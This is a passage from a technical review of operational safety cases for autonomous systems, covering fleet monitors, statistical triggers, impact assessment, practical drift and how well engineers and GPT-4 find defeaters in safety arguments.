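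Dario and colleagues also tested a check of the aircraft's position and angle, and another that used the detector's internal signals. Together, the three checks caught about half of the errors on the ordinary images but wrongly rejected 31% of all images.

A sharpness check might have caught the blur. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, used one on a self-driving delivery vehicle. If the camera image was not sharp enough, or the lidar detected an obstacle within the braking zone, the vehicle could stop itself and a remote operator could take over. The original design also included a monitor that would recognise untested situations and record them for the developers. The project did not implement this monitor, although it is the part a safety case needs most.

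A rise in the proportion of unusual images should trigger an impact assessment, but a single unusual image should not. If engineers set limits on four properties and each limit excludes 1% of ordinary images, up to 4% of images will fall outside at least one limit even if nothing has changed. At ten images a second, that is up to 1,440 an hour per car.

Separate limits also can't detect unusual combinations. The tests may have included low sun and wet roads, for example, but never both at once. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, deal with this by comparing each new condition with all the recorded ones. For a new condition x, they calculate a closeness aᵢ between 0 and 1 to each recorded condition i, and then combine the results:

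score(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

If x has a closeness of 0.5 to one recorded condition, 0.4 to another and 0 to the rest, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Engineers choose the minimum score by deciding how many acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. They can also set a warning level above the minimum that alerts them before the system leaves its known conditions.

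Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, allowing 10% mistaken exclusions. Over 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the operating context. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for one part and 46% for the other, because the recorded flights had not covered the rest. They point out that the score measures how plentiful the data are, not how safe a condition is. A dangerous condition that appears often in the records gets a high score.

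None of these measures can identify a new kind of scooter or a redesigned crossing. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that process images and text could recognise 232 features of the road environment, such as types of marking, weather and hard-to-read signs. The best result was 73%. They considered this good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight, but too low for use on board, where a missed feature could let the car drive in unsafe conditions and a false alarm could make it stop in dense traffic. The models they used, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better. Slower checks with human oversight can also be enough for a safety case, since engineers usually have days to decide whether the context has changed.

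### Warning before anyone is hurt

Even a whole fleet may be too small to monitor rare, severe harm. Suppose a safety case claims no more than one serious injury per 10 million miles. To detect a doubling of that rate with the same error rates as before, the 100 taxis would have to drive about 100 million miles. That would take 27 years and, at the doubled rate, cause about 20 serious injuries. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also notes that statistical models of failure rates for self-driving vehicles can require extensive mileage.

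Operators therefore need leading indicators. In the table of monitors, these include a late calibration, a drifting camera and unusual images. Missed pedestrians are a lagging indicator for the detector, but they are still a leading indicator for collisions because a miss does not always cause one. The car may stop anyway, or the pedestrian may step aside.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the approach behind BMW's Personal Pilot system, gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every minimum-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. A car performs such a manoeuvre, for instance by stopping, when it cannot safely continue. The team can learn from each case without waiting for enough of them to calculate a rate. One stop with a clear cause, such as a camera that fails in the cold, may be all the counter-evidence engineers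 need.

The weakness of a leading indicator is that its link to harm is an assumption. Six months between calibrations may be too long, or it may make no difference. Engineers can find out by checking whether cars overdue for calibration miss more pedestrians than recently calibrated ones.

### Who collects the data

The information for the nine monitors is spread across several organisations. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a responsible organisation to collate it, and they expect fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners to be involved. They add that national rules and international borders complicate this.

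A robotaxi company that maintains its own cars can collect nearly all the monitoring data itself. With privately owned cars, the manufacturer can read the software version remotely, but it may not hear about a new camera or windscreen, since an independent garage has little reason to report the work. The owner may not report a near miss either, especially if they think the manufacturer will restrict the car.

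When no report arrives, the manufacturer cannot tell whether nothing has changed or nobody has reported the change. The calibration trigger avoids this problem because it goes off after six months unless somebody records a calibration. Manufacturers could treat vehicle changes the same way, by requiring periodic confirmation that the sensors are the original ones. Better still, the car could send the serial numbers of its sensors automatically.

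Such features are much easier to include in the original design than to add later. In a German research project with four prototype vehicles, Schubert and colleagues found that communication between the people involved was a central difficulty. It was often unclear who needed what information. They propose appointing a coordinator to bring together safety engineers, who know what the safety case depends on; system engineers, who know how the components are connected; and experts on each function, who know how it can fail. This group would agree on a list of the measurements that each component must supply.

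The organisation also has to look at the data when no trigger has gone off. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect it to review every criterion regularly, and to reconsider the monitors if new technology or a change in the law makes better ones possible or necessary. Regular reviews can reveal slow trends that triggers don't catch. If the miss rate rises by 9% with each of five software releases, and engineers reset the baseline to the latest rate each time, the 10% trigger never goes off even though the rate has risen by 54%.

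### Arguing that the monitors are sufficient

Each monitor in the table comes from a challenge to a particular claim, so a reviewer can see why it is there. It is harder to show that there are enough monitors. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave the structure of such an argument for later work, but Ratiu and colleagues have drafted one for safety performance indicators (SPIs). Their top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. They divide this into three parts, and pair the challenges to each part with meta-SPIs. In shortened form:

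| Part of the argument | What developers have to show | Example of a challenge | Meta-SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lagging SPIs capture every loss, incident and near miss; leading SPIs give enough warning; SPIs cover all the important parts of the safety case | The leading SPIs may not predict well enough | A high-level claim fails with no violation lower down |
| Collection and analysis | Data collection is dependable; engineers analyse violations in time and find the root causes | Engineers may not have time to respond before a loss | An SPI is violated again before engineers finish analysing the previous violation |
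| Response | Engineers update the safety case, restrict operations or change the system, as necessary | The response may be late or ineffective | The same SPI is violated again after the response |

The pattern's main advantage is that it covers the whole process. A team could choose excellent monitors and still fail because nobody has time to read the results, and the second row would reveal this. But the pattern can't prove that the monitors are sufficient. Ratiu and colleagues raise the possibility that no set of SPIs is enough for a complex system in an open world. They describe the pattern as initial work and have yet to validate the meta-SPIs.

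The meta-SPIs also depend on good triggers. Suppose the fleet of 100 taxis used the 10% trigger over 1,000 miles. It would complete ten such stretches a day, and about three would set off the trigger even though nothing was wrong. New violations would arrive before engineers had finished with the old ones. Ratiu and colleagues treat such a backlog as a reason for immediate contingency measures, so a badly chosen threshold might lead the operator to restrict a fleet that has no fault.

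### Defeaters of the monitor itself

A more likely result is that staff would stop paying attention, like the train drivers in Kelly and McDermid's example who cancel a warning buzzer by reflex. In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) used eliminative argumentation during the development of an AI system that monitors data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. One of their defeaters is that false alarms might desensitise operators to the system's reports. They also considered the opposite risk, that operators might trust the system so much that they stop checking for themselves.

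Even a well-designed trigger can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose the miss rate has risen in 1% of the periods engineers check, and the trigger detects 80% of those rises but also goes off in 5% of the periods without one. Out of 10,000 periods, it goes off in 80 of the 100 with a rise and in 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Staff who learn this from experience may start to close alarms without investigating them.

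Engineers can write an operational defeater for how staff handle alarms, as they would for any other part of the safety case. The challenge claim is "staff close alarms without investigating them", and the counter-evidence could be alarms that staff close within seconds. The operator could also occasionally insert a known problem into the data and see whether anyone finds it.

A monitor can also fail in a way that makes the taxis look safer than they are. If the software that searches for missed pedestrians crashes, the recorded number falls to zero, and a trigger for a high miss rate will not go off. The 100 taxis drive 10,000 miles a day and are expected to miss about 20 pedestrians. A day with no misses would happen by chance about once in 500 million days, so engineers should also set a trigger for improbably low counts.

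## Assessing the impact when a trigger is reached

When a trigger goes off, engineers know that counter-evidence exists, but they often don't know what caused it, which claims it affects or whether the car has become more dangerous. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, engineers find this out through an impact assessment, which can also begin when a concern comes up in a planned review.

Engineers first review every branch of the safety argument that refers to the trigger, then look beyond those branches because some discoveries have wider effects. For instance, a newly discovered hazard undermines any claim that the hazard log is complete, wherever that claim appears. Kelly and McDermid's rules for tracing a challenge can help engineers find these effects.

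The engineers must then either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want them to judge the affected claims in context, because a component can perform worse than predicted while the car's risk stays tolerable.

### Explaining a rise in missed pedestrians

In the earlier example of 100 taxis, the object detection component missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing. Engineers therefore expect 640 misses in 320,000 miles and have set the trigger at 682. The fleet records 720. If nothing has changed since testing, a count that high would occur only about once in a thousand such periods. The rate is now 2.25 misses per 1,000 miles, and in this example SR1 allows 3.

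In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's argument, the challenge claim behind this trigger is that performance in operation does not satisfy SR1. At 2.25 misses, that claim is still false. But the high count weakens the inference from test results to performance on the road, so engineers should also attach the challenge to the claims about the test cases and the test platform.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several things that reaching this trigger might mean. Four of them are possible explanations, which different evidence would support:

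| Possible explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The test or design evidence was wrong | The extra misses occur in all the cars, in ordinary scenes, and have done so since the first day |
| The operating context differs from the prediction | The extra misses occur mainly in places or conditions that were rare in the tests |
| A subsystem performs worse than expected | The extra misses follow particular cars, parts or software versions |
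| Engineers defined the trigger incorrectly, so this is a false alarm | A recount with the search method from testing gives about 640 |

Engineers must also find out how far the problem extends. It may undermine claims higher in the argument, and it may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region.

An easy way to start is to sort the 720 misses by car, place and time. Suppose this shows that ten taxis from one depot recorded 144 misses in 32,000 miles, while the other 90 recorded 576 in 288,000 miles. The 90 taxis have a rate of 2 misses per 1,000 miles, the same as in testing. The ten have a rate of 4.5, well above what SR1 allows.

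Two explanations remain plausible. These ten taxis serve a waterfront district with strong reflections, and the depot has recently replaced their windscreens. To test which is responsible, the operator can send five of the ten to the city centre and five other taxis to the waterfront, with safety drivers on board. Each group drives 5,000 miles in ten days, during which a normal group would miss about 10 pedestrians and an affected group about 22. The likely cause is the operating context if the high rate stays at the waterfront, or the windscreens if it moves with the cars.

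### Sound and unsound rebuttals

Suppose instead that the misses are spread evenly across the fleet, and that halfway through the period engineers improved the software that searches recordings for missed pedestrians. They run the old version over all the recordings and it finds 644 misses. This is a sound rebuttal because the old software would also have found many more than 640 if the cars had become worse.

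Engineers record the rebuttal in GSN by keeping the fleet's count in the argument as a counter-solution. They add a counter-goal, "the rise comes from the new search software", support it with the recount, and put a cross over the original challenge. If the better software had been used throughout, the count would have been about 2.5 per 1,000 miles, so the figure of 2 from testing was probably too low as well. The component still satisfies SR1, but with less margin than stated in the safety case.

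In the example of the ten taxis, a manager would have very weak grounds for arguing that nobody needs to act because no taxi has hurt anyone, although Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention the absence of significant incidents as a possible basis for a rebuttal. If the claim in the safety case is at most one serious injury per 10 million miles, the chance of none in 320,000 miles is 97% when the claim is true and still 73% when the risk is ten times higher. The absence of injuries scores only 0.14 on the measure of evidential weight that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

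The fleet as a whole still satisfies SR1, as the manager could also point out, but this does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian at the waterfront.

A better rebuttal might be that another subsystem compensates, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest. Suppose the taxis have a separate emergency-braking system with its own radar, which stops for 99 of every 100 pedestrians the component misses. In testing, 0.02 pedestrians per 1,000 miles would have got past both systems. The figure for the ten taxis is now 0.045, more than double the rate in testing. If conditions at the waterfront also reduce the radar system's success rate to 95%, the figure is 0.225, or eleven times the rate in testing. Engineers therefore have to measure the second system in the same conditions and compare the result with a limit set at a higher level of the safety case.

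Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest that the trigger may have been reached in an isolated case, under unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Like any prediction, this claim needs its own operational defeater. If engineers blame smoke from a warehouse fire, for example, they should monitor for more smoke.

In the diagram, an unsound rebuttal looks the same as a sound one because both have a counter-goal, some evidence and a cross over the challenge. A reviewer can challenge the rebuttal, perhaps by claiming that 320,000 miles is too short to show that injuries have not become more likely. If that succeeds, the original challenge is valid again. The reviewer can do this only if the engineers wrote down their reasoning, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy require.

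### Restricting the fleet

If engineers can't find a rebuttal, they have to act. The operator might keep the cars out of a particular environment, lower their speed or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Robotaxi companies have taken such steps. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want engineers to rewrite the safety case for the interim, with the restrictions stated at the top, and to keep monitoring. Once the engineers have solved the problem, they revise the safety case again.

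The restriction has to match the cause. Keeping taxis away from the waterfront would work if reflections are to blame, but taxis with faulty windscreens would go on missing pedestrians elsewhere. Until the route swap identifies the cause, the operator should both keep the ten taxis out of normal service and keep the others away from the waterfront. A lower speed limit would help only in part, because a taxi won't brake for a pedestrian it never detects. It could save a pedestrian detected late, since under the braking assumptions used earlier a taxi needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 30 metres from 50 km/h.

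Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't say how long an assessment may take. In normal service, the ten taxis would miss about 4.5 pedestrians a day, compared with the 2 expected from testing. If they ran unrestricted during a two-week investigation, they would miss 35 more pedestrians than expected, which is a good reason to restrict them before investigating.

### When the camera drifts

The trigger for camera drift poses almost the opposite problem, because engineers know what is wrong with the car but not whether it matters. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that the drift could affect every subsystem that uses the camera, so engineers have to look for claims about the camera in different branches of the safety case. If the same camera also reads traffic lights, a test showing that pedestrian detection works as before would not show whether the car still reads the lights correctly.

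One rebuttal is that the drift makes no significant difference to any of these subsystems. Another is that the car can recalibrate its camera more often, automatically and without disturbing the user. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count both as rebuttals, but more frequent calibration changes the system, and it affects other parts of the safety case. Suppose the camera is allowed to drift by up to 0.6 degrees and the design assumed a drift of 0.1 degrees a month, which gives a calibration interval of six months. If the camera actually drifts by 0.2 degrees a month, it reaches the limit after three months. Engineers then also have to shorten the trigger for late calibration from six months to three, because otherwise a camera could be outside its limit for three months before the trigger goes off.

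### From a defeated claim to a change in risk

A cross over a claim shows where the argument has failed, but not whether the risk has risen by 1% or by a factor of ten. Denney and Pai raise this objection to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method and to similar ones, including their own earlier work on dynamic safety cases. They also point out that part of an argument can become invalid without reducing safety. The objection is fair, because Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask engineers to consider whether the risk is still tolerable but offer no way to calculate it.

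Denney and Pai's answer is to connect the measurements to a model of how accidents happen, as well as to the argument. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller steers it along the centreline of the runway. They draw a bow-tie diagram for one set of conditions, in which the aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway, with poor visibility and no crosswind:

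| Part of the bow-tie | Taxiing example |
|---|---|
| Threats | The controller steers away from the centreline; something hides the centreline markings |
| Prevention barriers | Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, perception failover |
| Top event | The aircraft strays too far from the centreline |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway (a runway excursion) |

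A risk model calculates the probability of an excursion from the probability of each threat and the integrity of each barrier (the probability that it works when needed). The target is no more than one excursion per million taxi operations.

Denney and Pai turn this target into indicators for particular conditions. If 10% of taxi operations take place in the conditions above, they allow one excursion per 100,000 of those operations. This seems too generous, because it already comes to one excursion per million operations overall and leaves no allowance for excursions in other conditions.

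Barriers also have indicators. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft should no longer rely on it. In the example it succeeded in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives it an integrity of 0.75. Its indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations. A barrier that works as well as it did in the tests would exceed this limit 47% of the time, so the indicator has the same weakness as a 10% trigger over 1,000 miles.

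Denney and Pai then imagine that the operator wants to get more aircraft through the runway, and lets them stray further before the failover acts. In the next 10 operations, the failover fails 4 times by the original definition of failure. They insist on keeping that definition even though the operator has relaxed the barrier, because engineers who relaxed both would lose the evidence of the change's effect.

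The new results update the old ones through Bayes' theorem, which in this case amounts to adding up the counts:

integrity of the failover: 24 / 32 = 0.75, then (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.714

probability of hidden markings: 10 / 200 = 0.05, then (10 + 4) / (200 + 10) ≈ 0.067

The probability that the markings are hidden *and* the failover fails was 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. It is now 0.067 × 0.286 ≈ 0.019, a rise of 52%. In the full model the probability of an excursion rises by slightly less, presumably because a controller fault can also cause one and has not become more likely. Denney and Pai express the change as a risk ratio:

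risk ratio = current probability / approved baseline = 0.00002386 / 0.000015998 ≈ 1.49

Aviation also uses broad risk categories, and this risk remains "low", so somebody who looked only at the category would not notice that the risk had risen by half.

The numbers are only illustrative. The baseline of 1.6 excursions per 100,000 operations is already above the target. The failover's integrity fell by only half a standard deviation, which could easily be chance, and Denney and Pai have not yet carried such uncertainty through the risk model. In the example, the six operations without a failure also count as successes, although hidden markings were recorded only four times. If hidden markings are the only condition that requires the failover, it failed all four times it was needed. Its integrity is then 24 / 36, or 0.67, and the probability of hidden markings with a failed failover has risen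 by 78%.

### Practical drift

Relaxing a single barrier did little harm in this example. Denney and Pai next suppose that the operator also delays emergency braking, which reduces the integrity of that barrier to about 0.96. The probability of an excursion rises to 2.4 per 10,000 operations, or 15 times the baseline, but there is still a 79% chance of no excursion in the next 1,000 operations. Staff would then see a busier runway and no accidents, and might well conclude that the changes were safe.

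Denney and Pai are describing practical drift, in which people gradually use up a system's safety margins through trade-offs that seem harmless when they make them. Nobody is trying to undermine safety. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general. Their remedy is to follow the risk ratio over time and fit a line to it. A rising line could reveal drift even if no single change had set off a trigger. (They reserve the term for changes inside the system. If something outside it changes, such as how often standing water hides the markings, the probabilities of the threats change instead.)

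If emergency braking works as well as before, the same calculation gives a risk ratio for hitting an undetected pedestrian of 2.25 for the ten taxis and 1.125 for the whole fleet, so the fleet's figure alone would make the problem look minor.

However, a risk ratio covers only the accidents in the diagram. If a trigger reveals a new hazard, engineers must add it to the model before the ratio can account for it. They still have to go through the safety case claim by claim, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose.

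### Deciding in advance how far belief should fall

Engineers can also specify before deployment how much each defeater should reduce their belief in a claim. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Victoria, presents a method for this called Certus. It has nine levels of belief: reject, very opposed, opposed, sceptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. Certus defines them mathematically using fuzzy sets, which allow a statement to be true to a degree. Engineers write rules for how belief in a claim depends on the evidence, claims and defeaters below it.

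One example concerns adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The top claim is that the system does not make the car less safe while it is disengaged. A defeater says that it might affect the car's electronics through unintended pathways. The manufacturer collects reports from the field of suspected interactions with other systems, and engineers write this rule:

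- If there are more than 10 reports, belief in the defeater is very high.
- Otherwise, engineers are sceptical about the defeater.

Further rules carry the effect up to the top claim. With 11 reports, belief in that claim is "very opposed", and with 8 it is "uncertain". The rules sensibly keep belief from rising above "uncertain" even if engineers reject the defeater completely, because no positive evidence supports the claim it attacks.

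The jump at 10 reports is harder to defend. If the true average is 8 reports per period, 11 or more will arrive by chance in about 18% of periods, and belief will fall by three levels although nothing has changed. Engineers could make the drop more gradual by adding steps to the rule.

Diemert has engineers set the required level of belief before they evaluate the case for deployment. Once the system is in service, they set criteria for continuing to operate it, such as belief in the top claim remaining at least "very high". If new data push belief below that level, someone must decide how to respond. Stopping the system is not always the best response. For example, a hospital might keep using an information system whose safety case has failed, because closing the hospital would be worse.

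Certus expresses engineers' opinion of a claim, but not how much harm could follow if the claim were false. They may be equally opposed to a claim about brakes and one about cabin lights, although only a brake failure is likely to kill anyone. The risk ratio captures that difference, but only for accidents that somebody has modelled, whereas Certus can be applied to any claim in the argument, so a team could reasonably use both. Diemert applied Certus to the safety case of a prototype medical device, but a trial by its inventor can't show whether other engineers would make better decisions with it.

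### Finding the claims that a change affects

All these methods depend on engineers finding the right claims to reassess. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes safety case maintenance as largely manual, costly and error-prone, with impact analyses that tend to be too pessimistic. This description rests on *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021), a review of 65 papers published from 2000 to 2020.

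These papers presented 26 approaches. According to Cârlan and colleagues' comparison, 17 of them could flag parts of a safety case that a change had not affected, and only two could express the impact in numbers. None is listed as dealing specifically with a changed operating environment or with new verification evidence. This is a serious gap for operational defeaters, which often concern such changes or evidence.

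Too many false warnings can be as harmful in impact assessment as in monitoring. Greater precision usually requires a narrower task. One of the more accurate approaches in the review treats every change as a change in a hardware component's failure rate, so it can calculate which claims still hold. It would be of little use for deciding whether reflections at a waterfront matter.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster et al., 2024) is a later attempt to automate more of this work. It links a safety case directly to the requirements, designs and analyses behind it. When one of these changes, the software finds the parts of the case that depend on it and can rerun formal proofs. The paper demonstrates this on an autonomous underwater vehicle and presents a prototype that re-evaluates the case with operational data.

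Abeywickrama and colleagues propose to label each claim in advance with its monitor and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence. When a monitor detects a violation, the software reopens the claim. Engineers then collect the logs and incident reports, and sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They decide which evidence to replace first according to its cost and its importance for safety. The "uncertain" category is useful because engineers don't have to choose between a rebuttal and a defeat before they know the facts. Using cost to set priorities is more doubtful, because a team might start with the claims whose evidence is cheapest to replace.

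So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use before deployment. It runs a mathematical model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store, and writes the results into a safety argument. The model assumes a 1% chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone on each move, which comes to 3.9% over four moves. If engineers estimated 2% per move from logs of real patrols, they could change the number. The software would then produce a new argument with a figure of about 7.8%, but someone would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

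### The temptation to explain counter-evidence away

An engineer may be able to write a rebuttal in an afternoon, whereas a restriction costs the operator money every day. The people who assess the impact may also have written the claim now in doubt. The result can resemble SCSC's example, in which engineers dismiss a growing number of in-service failures.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses when a safety performance indicator exceeds its threshold. After looking for the root cause, engineers either recalibrate their assumptions and thresholds or change the structure of the argument. Loba and colleagues expect various violations early in commercial operation that lead only to recalibration. For instance, if an automated truck too often fails to recognise heavy snowfall, its developer might adjust the permitted failure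 rate. The developer might also restrict where the truck may drive, or change the sensors.

Recalibrating a threshold can be legitimate, because the first value may have been little more than a guess. But a developer could also raise the threshold just to remove the violation. Loba and colleagues add that the argument should never be invalid after deployment. This requirement could increase the pressure to do this, since a quick rebuttal or a new threshold makes an argument look valid again. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's interim safety case is a more honest way to meet the requirement, because the operator admits that a claim has failed and argues for safety under tighter limits.

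Loba and colleagues expect safety arguments to come under scrutiny in liability cases. This gives developers a reason to make their rebuttals defensible, but it could also make them reluctant to record a challenge that they can't answer.

The best protection is to decide as much as possible before the data arrive. Certus does this with rules and operating criteria, and Denney and Pai do it by keeping the original definition of a failure. An operator could commit in writing to withdrawing any group of taxis that exceeds SR1's limit, and to returning them to service only after a rebuttal has passed review. Anyone who wanted to keep the ten taxis on the road would then have to overturn a written rule, which is harder to do quietly than judging the evidence generously.

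Someone who is not responsible for the fleet's revenue should review the engineers' rebuttal and ask what result would have made them abandon it. The recount of missed pedestrians passes this test, but the absence of injuries over 320,000 miles does not. If the engineers want a higher threshold, they should show that the car would still be safe enough at that threshold, and apply it to the old data to see which earlier alarms it would have suppressed.

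Keeping rebuttals open to revision also helps. Ratiu and colleagues check whether an indicator is violated again after a response, and the same check would work for rebuttals. If a team blames unusual weather three times in a year, the reviewer can ask for weather records and add those conditions to the tests. No published trial has yet tested any of these precautions at a company whose fleet was losing money while the engineers decided.

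## How well people and language models find defeaters, 2024 to 2026

Monitors and triggers work only for defeaters that somebody has thought of. Two measures of a search for defeaters are precision, the share of proposed defeaters that are worthwhile, and recall, the share of all worthwhile defeaters that the search found. Recall matters more for safety, but it is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Most published figures are for precision.

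### A taxonomy of known defeaters

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, wanted to give engineers something better than a blank page. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 and often found papers that contained part of a safety case but never mentioned defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments that they had written themselves for small drones. Two of them independently sorted the defeaters into types, and the team then agreed on seven categories:

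| Category | Types | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | The drone has flown successfully, so all its parts must work |
| Contextual | 5 | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | 4 | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | 5 | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication |
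| Structural | 2 | An electrical short damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | 1 | Somebody deliberately jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | 3 | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

Gohar and colleagues also call the contextual category "operational", but defeaters that arise in service appear in other categories too. They illustrate the types outside the logical fallacies with 20 examples. By a rough count, 13 of these depend on something that happens after deployment, and only five of the 13 are in the contextual category. (They give no count of real defeaters in each category, so these examples can't show how common operational ones are.)

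Most of the 13 defeaters are events within a single flight, such as a battery coming loose. Only two describe a lasting change that could leave a safety case out of date. In one, wind conditions in the drone's region shift over time, and in the other, new forms of wireless communication appear.

An engineer could use the taxonomy as a checklist. For the self-driving car, "outdated requirements" might prompt the engineer to notice that SR1 doesn't cover people on electric scooters, who were rare when it was written. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that people who follow a list may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. They tried the taxonomy on their own safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies for later.

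### What GPT-4 found in two industrial safety cases

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used GPT-4 to look for defeaters in two industrial safety cases. The cases cover an adaptive cruise control system (317 elements) and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider (506 elements). They gave the model nine fragments of argument and three kinds of prompt, which supplied background information, generic doubts, or specific challenges drawn from eliminative argumentation.

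GPT-4 produced 171 defeaters for two safety cases. The developers of those cases confirmed about 43 of them (25%) as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

Each defeater was supposed to include what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. One of the better ones was that the CERN argument relies entirely on a single system to detect beam loss, and the affected claim was named. A weaker one was that the effectiveness of the cruise control's "black box" radar and machine learning was uncertain. The reason given was sensible, that nobody can predict the failures of a system they haven't analysed, but no claim was identified.

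In a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information on all three points and about 5% contained hallucinations too severe to repair. Eight practitioners then used the tool while working on safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to their arguments. They found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. Critical Systems Labs, which took part in the research, has since built the feature into its safety case software.

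These eight people provide some of the most direct evidence of how defeater-finding works in practice, and an acceptance rate of 32% is high enough to be useful. If an engineer needs five minutes to judge each suggestion, finding one acceptable defeater takes about 16 minutes of review. But Viger's figures don't separate doubts about the argument as it stands from defeaters that might become true in service. An engineer can sometimes turn the first kind into the second. For the CERN defeater, the engineer would ask what evidence would show that the beam-loss detectors had started to fail.

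### Estimating what everyone missed

In the practitioners' study, only people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%. Viger doesn't give the totals behind these percentages. If both are shares of all the defeaters found, people and the model both found the remaining 47%, and that overlap can be used to estimate how many defeaters neither found.

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Out of every 100 defeaters, people found 70, and the model found 47 of those 70, or 67%. Suppose the model was equally good at finding the defeaters that people missed. The 30 that it found alone would then be 67% of about 45, which leaves about 15 that nobody found:

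missed by both ≈ (people only × model only) / both = 23 × 30 / 47 ≈ 15

The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that people and the model search independently. GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote, so some defeaters will be hard for both to find. For example, neither the model nor an engineer who has never visited the depot is likely to suspect that staff tick the cleaning log without cleaning the lenses. Eight practitioners are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the overlap is a rare clue about recall, and a team could collect the same kind of data by having two groups search separately and comparing their lists.

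### Experts disagree about what makes a good defeater

The precision figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on who judges the defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the scores that two reviewers had given GPT-4's defeaters. The reviewers scored each of the three parts as 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

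For the cruise control system, they gave the "why" part the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Because both gave most defeaters a 2, chance alone would have produced 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) ≈ −0.02

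Across the two safety cases and the three parts, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. These values are low partly because nearly every score was a 1 or a 2, which makes chance agreement high and kappa low even if the reviewers rarely differ by much. But a figure such as 52% could easily have been different with other reviewers.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace the reviewers with a classifier. They trained it mainly on the defeaters the reviewers agreed on, then tested it on the rest. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, where F1 combines precision and recall.

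That result is much weaker than it sounds. The same classifier scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately, so the higher figure apparently counts an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer's. That test is easy to pass when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, a rule that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer in 40 of the 42 test cases, and the classifier itself answered 2 in 40 of the 42.

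A bigger problem is that the scores measure how clearly a defeater is written, not how much it matters. A trivial defeater that is clear and specific can score higher than a vague one that points to a fatal flaw.

### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, are far more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works on language models and safety arguments, including six about generating defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the proposal worked.

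Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and assessors compared its answers with known defeaters. The model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. This is close to a measure of recall, but Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in such studies came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification involves. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not demonstrated that the idea works.

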